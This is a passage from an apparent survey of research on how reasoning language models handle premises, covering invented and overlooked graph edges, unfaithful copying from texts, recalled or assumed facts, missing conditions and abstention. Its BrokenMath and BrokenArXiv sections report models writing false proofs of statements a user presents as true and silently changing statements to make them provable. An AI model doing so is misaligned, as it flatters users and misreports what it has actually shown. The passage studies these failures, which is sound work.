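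To find invented edges, Heyman and Zylberberg wrote programs that scanned the models' text for claims about edges, then checked by hand the claims that looked false. The programs miss some false claims, so the counts are roughly minimums. For Gemini and the high setting of o3-mini, whose reasoning is hidden, they searched the explanations that came with wrong "impossible" answers. The explanations from o1-mini and the lower settings of o3-mini had too little detail to search.

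They then checked whether each wrong answer of "impossible" would have been right if the invented edges had existed. The table gives the highest and lowest results they report.

| Model and wording | Wrong "impossible" answers | Right if the invented edges were real |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Friends | 16 | 15 (94%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, Math | 39 | 33 (85%) |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta at low effort, Math | 143 | 17 (12%) |

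Invented edges can therefore account for nearly all of these errors in some models and few of them in others. Even a match does not prove that the edge caused the error, because several different additions might make a graph with many edges uncolourable, and an invented edge can be one of them by chance. Models also invented edges in many responses that did not end in a wrong "impossible", either because the graph was uncolourable anyway, the extra edge did no harm, or the model corrected itself.

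In the Math wording, the edge that models invented most often was generally (6,7), followed by (5,6) and (5,7). In the Friends wording, it was a friendship between George and Heather, the last two people in alphabetical order. No vertex is special in the random graphs, so the edges actually missing from them show no such pattern. Heyman and Zylberberg also gave two models 500 problems with 12 vertices and six colours, and the most common invented edge became (10,11), or Kathy and Larry in the Friends wording. The bias is therefore towards the end of the order rather than the numbers 6 and 7.

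### Testing the cause from answers alone

The written reasoning may not show what led a model to its answer, so a false edge in the text may not have affected the result. Heyman and Zylberberg therefore built two more problem sets that test the effect of invented edges through final answers only. Each set contains 100 eight-vertex graphs for each edge count from 20 to 23, and all the graphs have a valid four-colouring. Every graph in the second set, which they call adversarial, also lacks the edge (6,7) and would have no valid four-colouring if that edge were added.

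If models act on an invented edge (6,7), they should answer "impossible" more often on the adversarial set, but if they only mention false edges in passing, it should not matter which missing edge is the critical one. For almost every model and wording, errors rose from the original colourable problems to the first new set, and rose again on the adversarial set. Invented edges explained few of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini on its low setting made on the original problems, but a much larger share of their errors on the new sets.

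This is good evidence that invented edges cause wrong answers, although the two new sets may differ in another way. Heyman and Zylberberg confirmed that every graph in the first set has at least one missing edge that would make it uncolourable if added. But the more such edges a graph has, the more likely it is that (6,7) is one of them, so the adversarial graphs probably have more of them on average. That could make those graphs harder to colour, or make other invented edges more damaging. A cleaner comparison would use the same graphs in both sets and renumber the vertices in one so that the critical pair became 0 and 1.

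The paper also overturns the suggestion in the pair's earlier study that o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were bad at searching through possibilities. In that study, the models made more mistakes on graphs that are hard to colour without backtracking, but those graphs also tended to have more edges. Among 711 problems with 19 or 20 edges, both models generally did better on the graphs that require more search.

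### Edges that models overlook

Heyman and Zylberberg did not search for forgotten edges, because it is hard to show from a long text that a model has ignored something. They inferred that models forgot edges much less often than they invented them, since a forgotten edge would tend to produce an invalid colouring and those were uncommon. However, a forgotten edge makes the colouring invalid only if the model gives both of its ends the same colour, so some may have gone unnoticed.

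Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, did check for overlooked edges. They gave models a list of one-way edges and asked for a path from one vertex to another, in graphs that were often far larger. A path always existed. They read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's traces that ended in "no path" and 20 that ended in a wrong path. A trace could contain more than one fault.

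| Fault in the trace | "No path" (20 traces) | Wrong path (20 traces) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks a listed edge partway along | 15 | 13 |
| Overlooks an edge from the starting vertex | 5 | 3 |
| Invents an edge | 2 | 16 |

In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 considered an edge from 860 to 227 and then wrote that it "is not listed", although it was. In 11 of the 20 wrong paths, the model overlooked an edge partway along the path and invented one.

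Much of the apparent conflict between these results and the colouring experiments comes from the tasks. An extra edge cannot destroy a path, so a wrong "no path" usually requires an omission. Omissions alone cannot produce a wrong "impossible" in colouring, because removing an edge never makes a graph harder to colour. Neither study shows which fault is more common overall. Finding out would require counting both in a random sample of traces, including those with correct answers.

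Rameshkumar and colleagues also show that how hard copying is depends on the amount of material and its arrangement. On an older set of small graphs, DeepSeek-R1 found a correct path 96% of the time and o3-mini 99%. On large enough graphs, every model's accuracy fell to zero or close to it. The two reasoning models rarely reached their length limits, and their output contained edges from the beginning of the prompt, so a lack of space does not explain their failures.

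In a simpler version of the task, the graph was a single chain, so the model never had to choose between routes. Accuracy still fell quickly as the chains got longer. But when the prompt listed the edges in the order of travel, all the models were nearly perfect. Much of the difficulty must therefore lie in finding the next statement in a jumbled list.

### Copying from documents and arguments

Copying is easy to check when a problem is given as a list of edges, but most problems are written in prose. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) studied how well models keep to a supplied text. They count a step as faithful if the text directly supports or logically implies each of its claims. Ten models wrote about 160,000 traces for questions from four existing collections. Questions in MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA require facts from several Wikipedia passages, while those in ReClor and LogiQA come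 from logical reasoning exams.

The researchers derived their error categories from criticisms of individual steps, which a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote in its own words. It found fault with more than 30,000 steps. A program grouped similar criticisms into 138 clusters, leaving out the 14% that fitted none, and the researchers merged the clusters into broader categories. Nearly all the exam errors had fallen into a single cluster about faulty logic, so they reran those with a prompt that asked for more detail about the logical structure. The final set had eight categories, four for each kind of source.

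The researchers had a second model, Gemma-4-31B, criticise the same steps and matched its comments to the nearest existing clusters. They did this to check that the categories did not just reflect one model's way of describing errors. The table shows each category's share of the errors in its group according to each critic. The paper's percentages do not quite add up to 100%.

| Category | Example | Qwen | Gemma |
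|---|---|---|---|
| **Wikipedia questions** | | | |
| Groundedness violation | The model decides that a film director died in Rome, partly because a passage mentions an embassy there | 39.5% | 42.5% |
| Confusion | It gives Finland the Dutch word for a type of college | 47.2% | 44.2% |
| Evidence neglect | It writes that the text does not date a building, but the text does | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Contradiction | It has the Russians winning a battle that, in the text, the French won | 5.4% | 6.1% |
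| **Exam questions** | | | |
| Rule violation | It sends Berto to Canada although the text rules this out | 27.4% | 26.2% |
| Reversed reasoning | The text makes unity necessary for political influence, and the model makes disunity necessary | 25.7% | 13.3% |
| Overreaching claim | It turns "almost all" into "every" | 23.8% | 28.4% |
| Wrong argument reading | It treats Napoleon as a member of the alliance that fought him | 21.7% | 25.7% |

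The four Wikipedia categories correspond closely to the four copying faults. In confusion, the model attaches a fact to the wrong item; in contradiction, it alters the fact; and in evidence neglect, it leaves the fact out. Groundedness violation covers invention, but also outside knowledge and unsupported guesses, such as the one about the director. Its largest clusters were fabricated facts, with about 2,700 steps, and invalid logical leaps, with about 1,500. The low figure for evidence neglect probably understates omissions, since the category mainly covers cases where a model states that information is missing. When a model ignores a sentence without saying so, a critic may find nothing to flag.

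Pham and colleagues call the exam categories inference errors, but several of the examples are errors in copying the problem statement. One changes "almost all" to "every", which alters a premise before any reasoning begins, and another sends Berto to Canada, which ignores a stated rule. A count of their "inference errors" will therefore include some wrong premises.

The researchers also repeated the whole process with Gemma as the critic and arrived at the same eight categories. This agreement is limited confirmation, because people again decided how to merge the clusters. They put clusters named "Direct Contextual Contradiction" and "False Negative Context Claim" under wrong argument reading, although the names seem closer to contradiction and evidence neglect.

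For the test set, people labelled 2,044 steps from 437 traces. Annotators in each pair agreed well on whether a step was faithful (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect) and slightly less well on the type of error (0.75). Groundedness violations made up 46.2% of the errors on Wikipedia questions, while overreaching claims and wrong argument readings each made up 34.4% of those on exam questions. Between 44% and 49% of the steps on Wikipedia questions were unfaithful, compared with about 30% on exam questions. The researchers deliberately picked traces on which three language-model judges had disagreed, so these are not normal error rates.

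Finding these errors is easier than identifying their category. Pham and colleagues score evaluators with F1, which combines the share of real errors they catch with the share of flagged steps that are real errors. Gemini-3.1-Pro did best, with 81.5 out of 100 for finding unfaithful steps and 72.1 for naming the category. GPT-5.4 scored 78.5 and 58.4, and Llama-3.1-8B only 45.8 and 26.9. Defining the categories for evaluators also helps them find errors. Without the list of categories, Gemma-4-31B's score for finding unfaithful steps dropped from 77.5 to 68.8. After training on labelled examples, a small model with four billion parameters scored 64.8 for naming categories, more than GPT-5.4, though it found fewer errors.

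### Losing the place in a long task

Copying errors can also build up in tasks where every step is simple. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models seven kinds of task that can be made longer without making any single step harder. In one, a coin starts heads up, and each person on a list either flips it or leaves it alone. At each step, the model has to retrieve the next person and action from the problem and the coin's current state from its own text, then work out the new state.

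The researchers listed eight possible errors for this task. A model can incorrectly recall the starting state, a name, an action or the current state, or it can update the state incorrectly. It can also write too few or too many steps, or copy the final state incorrectly into its answer. The list separates copying errors from computation errors. The table shows the main errors of Qwen2.5-7B on five of the tasks.

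| Task | Tasks solved | Main error | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 coin actions | 46.2% | copies the wrong name | 78.6% |
| Adding and subtracting 50 numbers | 41.0% | copies the wrong operation | 76.3% |
| Counting objects in a list of 30 | 52.0% | copies the wrong name | 96.2% |
| Multiplying a 3-digit by a 6-digit number | 40.0% | takes the wrong digit or shifts a result wrongly | 96.3% |
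| Joining the last letters of 10 words | 2.0% | adds a letter to the string wrongly | 52.1% |

In the first three tasks, the main error is a wrong borrowed premise. In joining letters, the main error occurs when the model updates its own result. Multiplication has errors of both kinds. As the tasks got longer, the main errors became much more common, while the others changed little.

A wrong name in the coin task probably matters because the model has jumped to another line of the list and then copies the wrong action too, or skips some. The name alone shouldn't change the result, which depends only on who flips and who doesn't. Llama 3 8B's main error on the same task, however, was copying the final state wrongly into its answer (72.4% of errors). There the model miscopied its own text, so not all copying errors involve the prompt.

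### Why copying fails

Heyman and Zylberberg note that the edge list stays available to the model throughout its reasoning. They suggest that reasoning models may not properly distinguish the prompt from their own, less reliable text, and that marking each token as prompt or model output might help. This confusion would explain why a model keeps using a false edge after writing it down, since it could later treat the edge as given. It does not explain why the model wrote the edge in the first place, or why it prefers the highest-numbered vertices. They did not test this explanation. One direct test would be to insert a false edge into a model's reasoning and see whether marking the prompt makes the model less likely to use that edge.

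They also suggest that models represent numbers or order poorly and mix up items near the end. This explanation fits the bias better, and the results with names suggest that the problem is order rather than digits. But the sample prompts list the edges in numerical order, so an edge between the last two vertices would also come at the very end of the list. The bias might come from that position in the list instead. Shuffling the list would distinguish the two explanations, and the chain results of Rameshkumar and colleagues already show that the order of the edges can matter a lot.

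Li and colleagues studied the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. When Qwen2.5-7B copied a wrong name, the correct name was usually still among the leading candidates in the heads that help write the answer, but other heads had strengthened the wrong one. Switching off certain individual heads raised the average probability of the correct word by about 0.6 on a sample of errors. The researchers then built a system that switches off such heads when the model seems uncertain, which raised average accuracy over the seven tasks from 41.7% to 48.5%. When they gave the system the exact locations of the errors, accuracy reached 61.3%.

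In these cases, the model had located the right information but something overrode it. This explanation has stronger support than the others because the researchers changed the model and the errors decreased. It does not show why copying in particular goes wrong, though, since the same few heads were also involved in calculation errors. The main experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters and short chains of thought. A brief test on a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 found an average improvement of four percentage points on three tasks.

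A different proposal, *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), attributes these errors to the lack of an explicit description of the problem. It recommends that a model write down the items, rules and constraints before reasoning. That could help with long documents, where a rule is easy to miss. It seems less promising for graph colouring, where models add constraints even though the prompt already contains a complete and clearly labelled list. They could make the same mistake when they write their own list.

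Training may also play a part. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) uses artificial graphs to study how such errors emerge as a model learns, and describes two mechanisms, which it calls path reuse and path compression. In path reuse, memorised knowledge overrides the context, much as a familiar association overrides a stated constraint in the examples from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026). In path compression, a multi-step route that the model has often followed collapses into a direct link. That link would look like an invented edge, but path compression does not obviously explain a preference for (6,7) in fresh random graphs.

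Researchers disagree about whether training models to reason makes them less faithful. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning alone tends to increase hallucination, but adding training on worked examples can reduce it. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), who record unsupported premises separately from invalid inferences, reviewed 58 sources on this kind of trade-off. They found no matched comparison showing that an intervention improved reasoning but made a model less reliable about facts.

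In a small experiment on faithfulness to a supplied text, Pham and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with a reward for correct answers only. The smallest model's answer score on Wikipedia questions rose from 17.7 to 39.1, but its faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6. This model has 1.7 billion parameters. Faithfulness also fell slightly in the largest model and rose slightly in the middle one. When the researchers added a reward for faithful steps, faithfulness rose in all three, and the answers improved as well. Rewarding only the answer does little to discourage inaccurate copying when a wrong premise can still lead to the right result.

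The colouring experiments used models from late 2024 and early 2025, and the 2026 work on newer models tests related abilities but does not count invented edges. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 received logical formulas that did not mention graphs. It recognised that the formulas described a colouring problem in more than a dozen of 70 problems, and in one example it reconstructed the underlying graph, so it can represent edges well at least some of the time. But o3-mini was also almost perfect on graphs with eight vertices, and it began to invent edges more noticeably on graphs with twelve. Repeating the adversarial test with larger graphs would show whether newer models still invent edges. The test needs only final answers, so it would work even for models that hide their reasoning.

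## Premises the problem does not state: recalled facts and assumptions

A grid puzzle or a list of edges contains everything a model needs apart from some arithmetic. Most other problems leave a lot out. A physics question may not give the density of water, a proof relies on theorems the question doesn't state, and a legal argument depends on statutes and earlier cases. The model has to recall these from training. Error categories drawn from grid puzzles don't cover misremembered facts. Models also fill gaps with assumptions, some of them unwritten.

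### Recalled facts that are false or do not apply

A recalled fact can be false, or it can be true in general but not in the case at hand. In Wei and colleagues' question about whether a pear sinks in water, a model that recalls the pear's density as 1.6 grams per cubic centimetre instead of 0.6 will wrongly conclude that it sinks. If asked whether a fresh egg sinks in the Dead Sea, a model may recall that fresh eggs sink in water, which is true of tap water, but the Dead Sea is salty enough for the egg to float.

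Looking up a recalled fact shows whether it is true, but not whether it applies to the problem. To check that it applies, a reader has to compare the conditions under which the fact holds with the conditions in the problem. A mathematical proof can misapply a true fact in the same way, by using a real theorem when one of its conditions isn't met.

Training a model to reason can change how well it answers factual questions. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions, with no documents to consult, and found that the result depended on the training method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after reasoning training for one model per method.

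| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Imitation of a stronger model's reasoning only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

All four models that went through both stages improved. The other two rows show the largest average drops in their groups across the two sets of questions. One model in those groups, trained only by imitation, barely changed. A drop doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the fact. Yao and colleagues found that models trained by only one method tended to repeat the same flawed line of thought in different words, and that those trained only by reinforcement learning sometimes gave an answer that didn't match their reasoning.

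A model can also recall a fact correctly and then change it to suit the task. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, although much of the best-known work on these topics appeared at conferences. With reasoning off or at its minimum, 74.8% of GPT-5.2's suggestions and 66.0% of Gemini's were real papers but not journal articles. With more reasoning, these figures fell to 13.2% and 26.0%, but 11–13% of the suggestions were now real papers with altered details, such as a conference paper credited to a journal, and another 11–12% did not exist. The prompt required every field to be filled in and forbade any explanation, so the models had little opportunity to object.

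### Old solutions to changed puzzles

In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model remembers the solution to a puzzle that has changed. They wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles by hand, altering details so that the answer changed. The strongest models solved the original puzzles almost perfectly but often gave the familiar solution to a variant, an error the researchers call phantom recall.

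In one classic puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all go the same way and the chance is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4. One model's response included a note interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The wording is odd enough that a person might also suspect a misprint.

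In another variant, a condemned man must choose between a room full of fire, a room of armed shooters, and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the usual version, the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead. One model kept the usual answer, the lions, and supported it with the false claim that they would be dead or extremely weak after three days.

Of the six closed models, OpenAI's o3 did best, solving 89 of the 149 variants (59.7%). Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five smaller open models solved between 22.1% and 49.7%. Long reasoning seems to help, since o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 got wrong. Some failures are not phantom recall, and some expected answers are debatable. In one riddle, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without "getting a single fur wet", and the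 expected answer is that the dog is bald. The annotators marked any answer with a different meaning as wrong, even if it was plausible.

Four of the researchers had also worked on the grid-puzzle classification, and most of their labels for wrong premises are renamed from it. The researchers examined 50 reasoning chains, ten from each of the five open models. The table gives the range across models.

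| Label | Grid-puzzle code | Share of premise errors |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 2 | 24–27% |
| Unsupported assumption | 3 | 21–23% |
| Evidence misrepresentation | 1 | 18–22% |
| Cascading error | 4 | 17–20% |
| Faulty postulate | 6 | 13–15% |

None of these labels is for recalled premises, although the benchmark is about recall. Annotators have to label a detail the model recalled from the old puzzle as misrepresentation or unsupported assumption, so the table cannot show how often phantom recall occurred. The team also built an automatic labelling system with GPT-4o and instructed it to compare each premise only with the puzzle, so it could also flag a true fact from outside the puzzle. The system agreed with human annotators 71% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other about 91% of the time.

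Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried prompting models not to use outside knowledge or memorised solutions, and to name any missing information rather than make assumptions about it. With this prompt, the open models' accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. A ban on outside knowledge suits riddles but would make many problems in science and law impossible to solve.

### Associations that outweigh a constraint

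The paper *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that such errors happen when a strong association from training outweighs a constraint in the prompt. In its main example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because it is usually associated with short distances, even though the car has to get there too.

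The paper describes this as a competition between two paths. Each path combines a cue in the prompt, k, with the kind of task that the cue suggests, t. The correct path (k\*, t\*) leads to the right answer y\*, and the shortcut (kₛ, tₛ) leads to the wrong answer yₛ. If π(k, t) is the frequency of a pair in the training data, then for a prompt z, approximately,

P(yₛ | z) / P(y\* | z) ≥ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k\*, t\*)] × [P(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) / P(y\* | z; k\*, t\*)]

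The last factor compares how strongly each path favours its own answer, and the paper assumes that this factor is at least 1. The wrong answer therefore becomes more likely than the right one if the shortcut was sufficiently more common in training.

Much of this result comes from the assumptions. One is that once the prompt has brought up the two cues, the rest of the prompt does not change their relative weight, but a constraint should change that weight. The formula describes what follows if a model gives the constraint too little weight, but does not explain why it does so. The paper accepts that a model may avoid the error if it has often seen the two cues together in training.

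The paper's first experiment uses 2,925 questions that describe a scientist in a way that fits two similar people, then add a fact that rules one of them out. It tested models from four families, each at two levels of reasoning. When the models saw only the two names and the description, their error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. For each item, the models also answered two separate questions about the deciding facts. At its lower reasoning level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both correctly for 76.3% of the items but still chose the wrong scientist in 19.0% of those cases. These cases made up 60.7% of its errors. In all eight settings, at most 5.5% of a model's errors were on items where it got both factual questions wrong.

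When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the highest error rate fell to 3.4%, and six of the eight settings produced no errors. The profiles let the models take their premises from the prompt instead of recalling them. The models could therefore evidently make the comparison, but without the profiles they had trouble recalling the right fact while making it.

The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, but every setting had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest, so a simple preference for famous people doesn't explain the errors. The paper suggests that the relevant associations are more specific, such as a link between a person and an award. This part of the explanation remains untested because the paper could not measure how often those links appeared in the training data. More reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%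 and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%, but Gemini's rose slightly, from 2.5% to 3.2%.

The second experiment is closer to the car wash example, with 500 everyday choices in which the prompt contains the deciding constraint. In one, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. DeepSeek chose wrongly in 36.4% of cases, Claude in 16.2%, GPT in 8.8% and Gemini in 3.6%. Gemini helped write the first experiment's questions about scientists, so comparisons between model families are less reliable in that experiment.

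### Three kinds of assumption

An assumed premise has no support from the problem, an earlier step or recalled knowledge, and it may be true or false. The answer depends on the assumption unless the reasoning later removes that dependence, which logicians call discharging the assumption.

An open hypothesis does no harm if the model later discharges it, and there are two common ways to do this. Let Γ be the statements in the problem and A the hypothesis.

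- **Proof by contradiction:** if Γ and A together lead to a contradiction, then Γ alone shows that A is false.
- **Case split:** if Γ shows that A or B must be true, and C follows from Γ in either case, then C follows from Γ alone.

Both work in the hotel puzzle, where four guests stay 2, 3, 4 and 5 days. Underwood has room 114, Owens stays 3 days, the guest in 320 stays one day fewer than Underwood, and Parker stays one day longer than the guest in 314. Suppose Underwood stays 4 days. That leaves 2 and 5 days for Parker and Zamora. Parker cannot stay 2 days, because the guest in 314 would then stay only 1 day, so Parker stays 5. The guest in 314 then stays 4 days and must be Underwood. But Underwood has room 114, so the supposition is false.

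A case split can show how long Zamora stays without determining how long Underwood stays. Underwood must stay 4 or 5 days, because a 2-day stay would give the guest in 320 only one day and Owens has the 3-day stay. If Underwood stays 4 days, the stays left for Parker and Zamora are 2 and 5 days, and if Underwood stays 5, they are 2 and 4. Parker cannot stay 2 days in either case, so Zamora does. The conclusion is sound even though one of the two cases is impossible.

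A hypothesis becomes a problem when the model never discharges it. Suppose a model writes, "Let's assume Underwood stays 4 days. The guest in 320 then stays 3 days, so Owens has room 320", and puts Owens in 320 in its final table. Every step after the assumption is correct, but the answer still depends on it. If the model guesses 5 days instead, it gets the correct table but still hasn't ruled out 4. It could discharge the assumption by checking the finished table against all the clues, because the puzzle has only one solution.

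A silent assumption is a premise that a model uses but does not state. For example, a model might write, "The guest in 320 stays one day fewer than Underwood, and Owens stays 3 days, so Underwood stays 4." This step works only if Owens has room 320. A reader has to infer that premise, and could just as reasonably call the step invalid.

The grid-puzzle codes for assumptions, 3 and 6, do not record whether the model discharged an assumption. Discharged assumptions are common in long reasoning traces. In 1,260 traces, Lee and colleagues found 161 patterns in which later reasoning refuted an assumption, as in a proof by contradiction, and 2,514 in which the model went from one assumption to another, mostly to search through cases. Together, these patterns covered 41.9% of the statements labelled as assumptions.

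A false assumption is not an error in itself. A proof by contradiction succeeds only if the assumption is false, and when a model tries several mutually exclusive options, at most one can be true. An evaluator that counts every false assumption as an error would penalise a model for searching thoroughly. A better test is whether each step follows from the assumption, and whether the final answer still depends on it.

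The 41.9% does not measure how often models handled assumptions correctly, because a model can move from one case to the next without covering every case. The remaining 58.1% may include harmless simplifications as well as undischarged guesses. The label does not cover unstated assumptions, so the count leaves them out.

### Problems with a missing condition

Silent assumptions are hard to find in ordinary problems, so researchers remove a necessary condition and see whether the model invents a replacement. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define such problems precisely. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow from the premises P. Removing a premise Pᵢ creates a missing-premise problem if

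- |F(P, Q)| = 1, so that the original problem has exactly one answer, and
- |F(P without Pᵢ, Q)| ≠ 1, so that the shortened problem does not.

The cafeteria problem becomes unanswerable if it no longer gives the number of apples used for lunch. The right response is to point out the gap or ask for the number. Researchers call this abstaining.

Fan and colleagues removed a number from each of 582 grade-school problems. The table shows how often some of the models abstained and how many tokens their responses contained.

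| Model | Reasoning model | Abstained | Length, number missing | Length, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Gemini 1.5 | no | 54.5% | 103 | 156 |
| o1 | yes | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | yes | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

When a number was missing, the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much, repeatedly returning to the question and guessing what the user meant. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. Fan and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning training handle missing premises much better. The results on response length clearly support this, but those on abstention support it less, since o1, a reasoning model, abstained more often than any other model on these problems. All the models were worse at spotting the missing premise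 in competition mathematics. On a set of 58 such problems, o1 abstained 30.8% of the time, GPT-4o 15.4% and DeepSeek-R1 3.8%.

Many models answer a question even after noting in their reasoning that information is missing. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models noted missing information and how often they abstained, using mathematical, scientific, historical and medical questions. A Qwen3 thinking model with 30 billion parameters noted the missing information in 52.9% of its traces but abstained in only 21.1%. For a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 45.3% and 18.6%. Both models therefore answered in about 60% of the cases where they had noted the problem. Someone who reads only the answer may not see an assumption that the trace states.

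Telling the models to first check for missing information raised abstention to 65.8% for Qwen3 and 52.7% for the distilled model. Gu and colleagues then trained them to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. Qwen3's abstention reached 72.4%, but its accuracy on complete questions fell from 97.5% to 93.4%. The distilled model's abstention reached 88.5%, and its accuracy on complete questions fell from 91.8% to 86.8%.

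Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* that models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. Reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters were better at answering complete questions than at abstaining from incomplete ones, while their counterparts without reasoning training were better at abstaining. Rewarding models for stopping once they had settled whether information was missing improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter.

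The same researchers also tested people and analysed responses from 83 participants. These participants spent about as long on incomplete questions as on complete ones, and judged more accurately than the models when to abstain. But the people had an easier task, because they saw examples first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models had to decide how to respond without these options, although their prompt warned that information might be missing.

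### False statements to prove

A problem can also contain a false statement, and models may accept it because the user presents it as true. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) turned 501 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into requests to prove something false. For example, a problem that asked for the difference between two areas became a request to show that the difference was 40, which is false. A language model drafted the changes, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked them.

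GPT-5 produced a false proof in 28.5% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 33.1%, o4-mini in 46.3% and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70.1%. Models accepted false statements more often when they could not solve the original problem. On proof problems, GPT-5's rate was 20.8% when it could solve the original and 47.2% when it could not. Lack of ability explains only part of this, though. When told to disprove the false statements, Qwen3-4B succeeded in the vast majority of cases, yet it had "proved" 55.5% of them when asked for a proof.

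Newer models do better on a harder test. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe BrokenArXiv, which asks models to try to prove claims that recent research papers have refuted. Its scoring distinguishes silent assumptions from open ones:

- 0 points for claiming to prove the false statement
- 1 point for silently changing the statement, for example by adding an assumption
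- 2 points for admitting to a change, an incomplete proof or an inability to prove the statement
- 3 points for pointing out that the statement is false

A model that always admitted it could not prove the statement would score 66.7%. The table shows results from three monthly editions in 2026.

| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
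| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

GPT-6 Astra gave no false proofs in its 168 responses to the August edition. It identified the statement as false in 77 of them and reported that it could not prove it in the other 91. This is a large improvement on GPT-5's 28.5% on the earlier test, but some of it may come from the wording. BrokenArXiv's prompts use the phrase "try to prove", which makes it easier to report failure than an instruction to show that something is true. The problem persists in some recent models, including Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1, which had low scores.

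Sometimes the user would want the model to restore a missing condition. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra worked on a list of 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, 92 of which were still open. It produced answers to 11 of the 92, but two of these worked only because the list had accidentally left out conditions. Both answers were correct for the statements as written but did not solve the problems that mathematicians had meant to pose. A model that silently restored the conditions would have worked on the intended problems, but readers would not have learned that the list had left them out.

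## Derived premises and the errors they inherit

A misread clue, a false memory or a bad guess can make one step wrong, and later steps can then use its conclusion as a premise. A model can copy that premise exactly, reason correctly from it and still reach a false conclusion. To trace these errors, a reader has to work out which earlier results each step uses, and whether a mistake was made in that step or inherited from an earlier one.

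### The dependency graph

A dependency graph is a diagram with a point for each step and an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it. In a simple example problem, a school buys 14 boxes of 6 pens, finds that 20 of the pens are faulty, and shares the rest equally among 8 classes. How many pens does each class get?

1. 14 × 6 = 84 pens
2. 84 − 20 = 64 good pens
3. 64 ÷ 8 = 8 pens per class

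Each step uses the result just before it, so the graph of these three steps is a straight line. If the problem also asks what the school paid, at £0.50 a pen, the model might add 84 × 0.50 = £42 as step 4, which uses the result of step 1 but not those of steps 2 and 3. A mistake in step 1 would then make both the cost and the number of pens per class wrong, while a mistake in step 2 would not affect the cost.

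A premise can also come from further back. In the correct solution to the hotel puzzle, the step that gives Parker a stay of 4 days relies on the conclusion immediately before it, that Parker does not stay 5 days, and on one from five steps earlier, that Parker does not stay 2 days. Tyagi and colleagues' rule for "so" and "therefore" sentences looks only at the previous conclusion, so it would miss an error in the older one.

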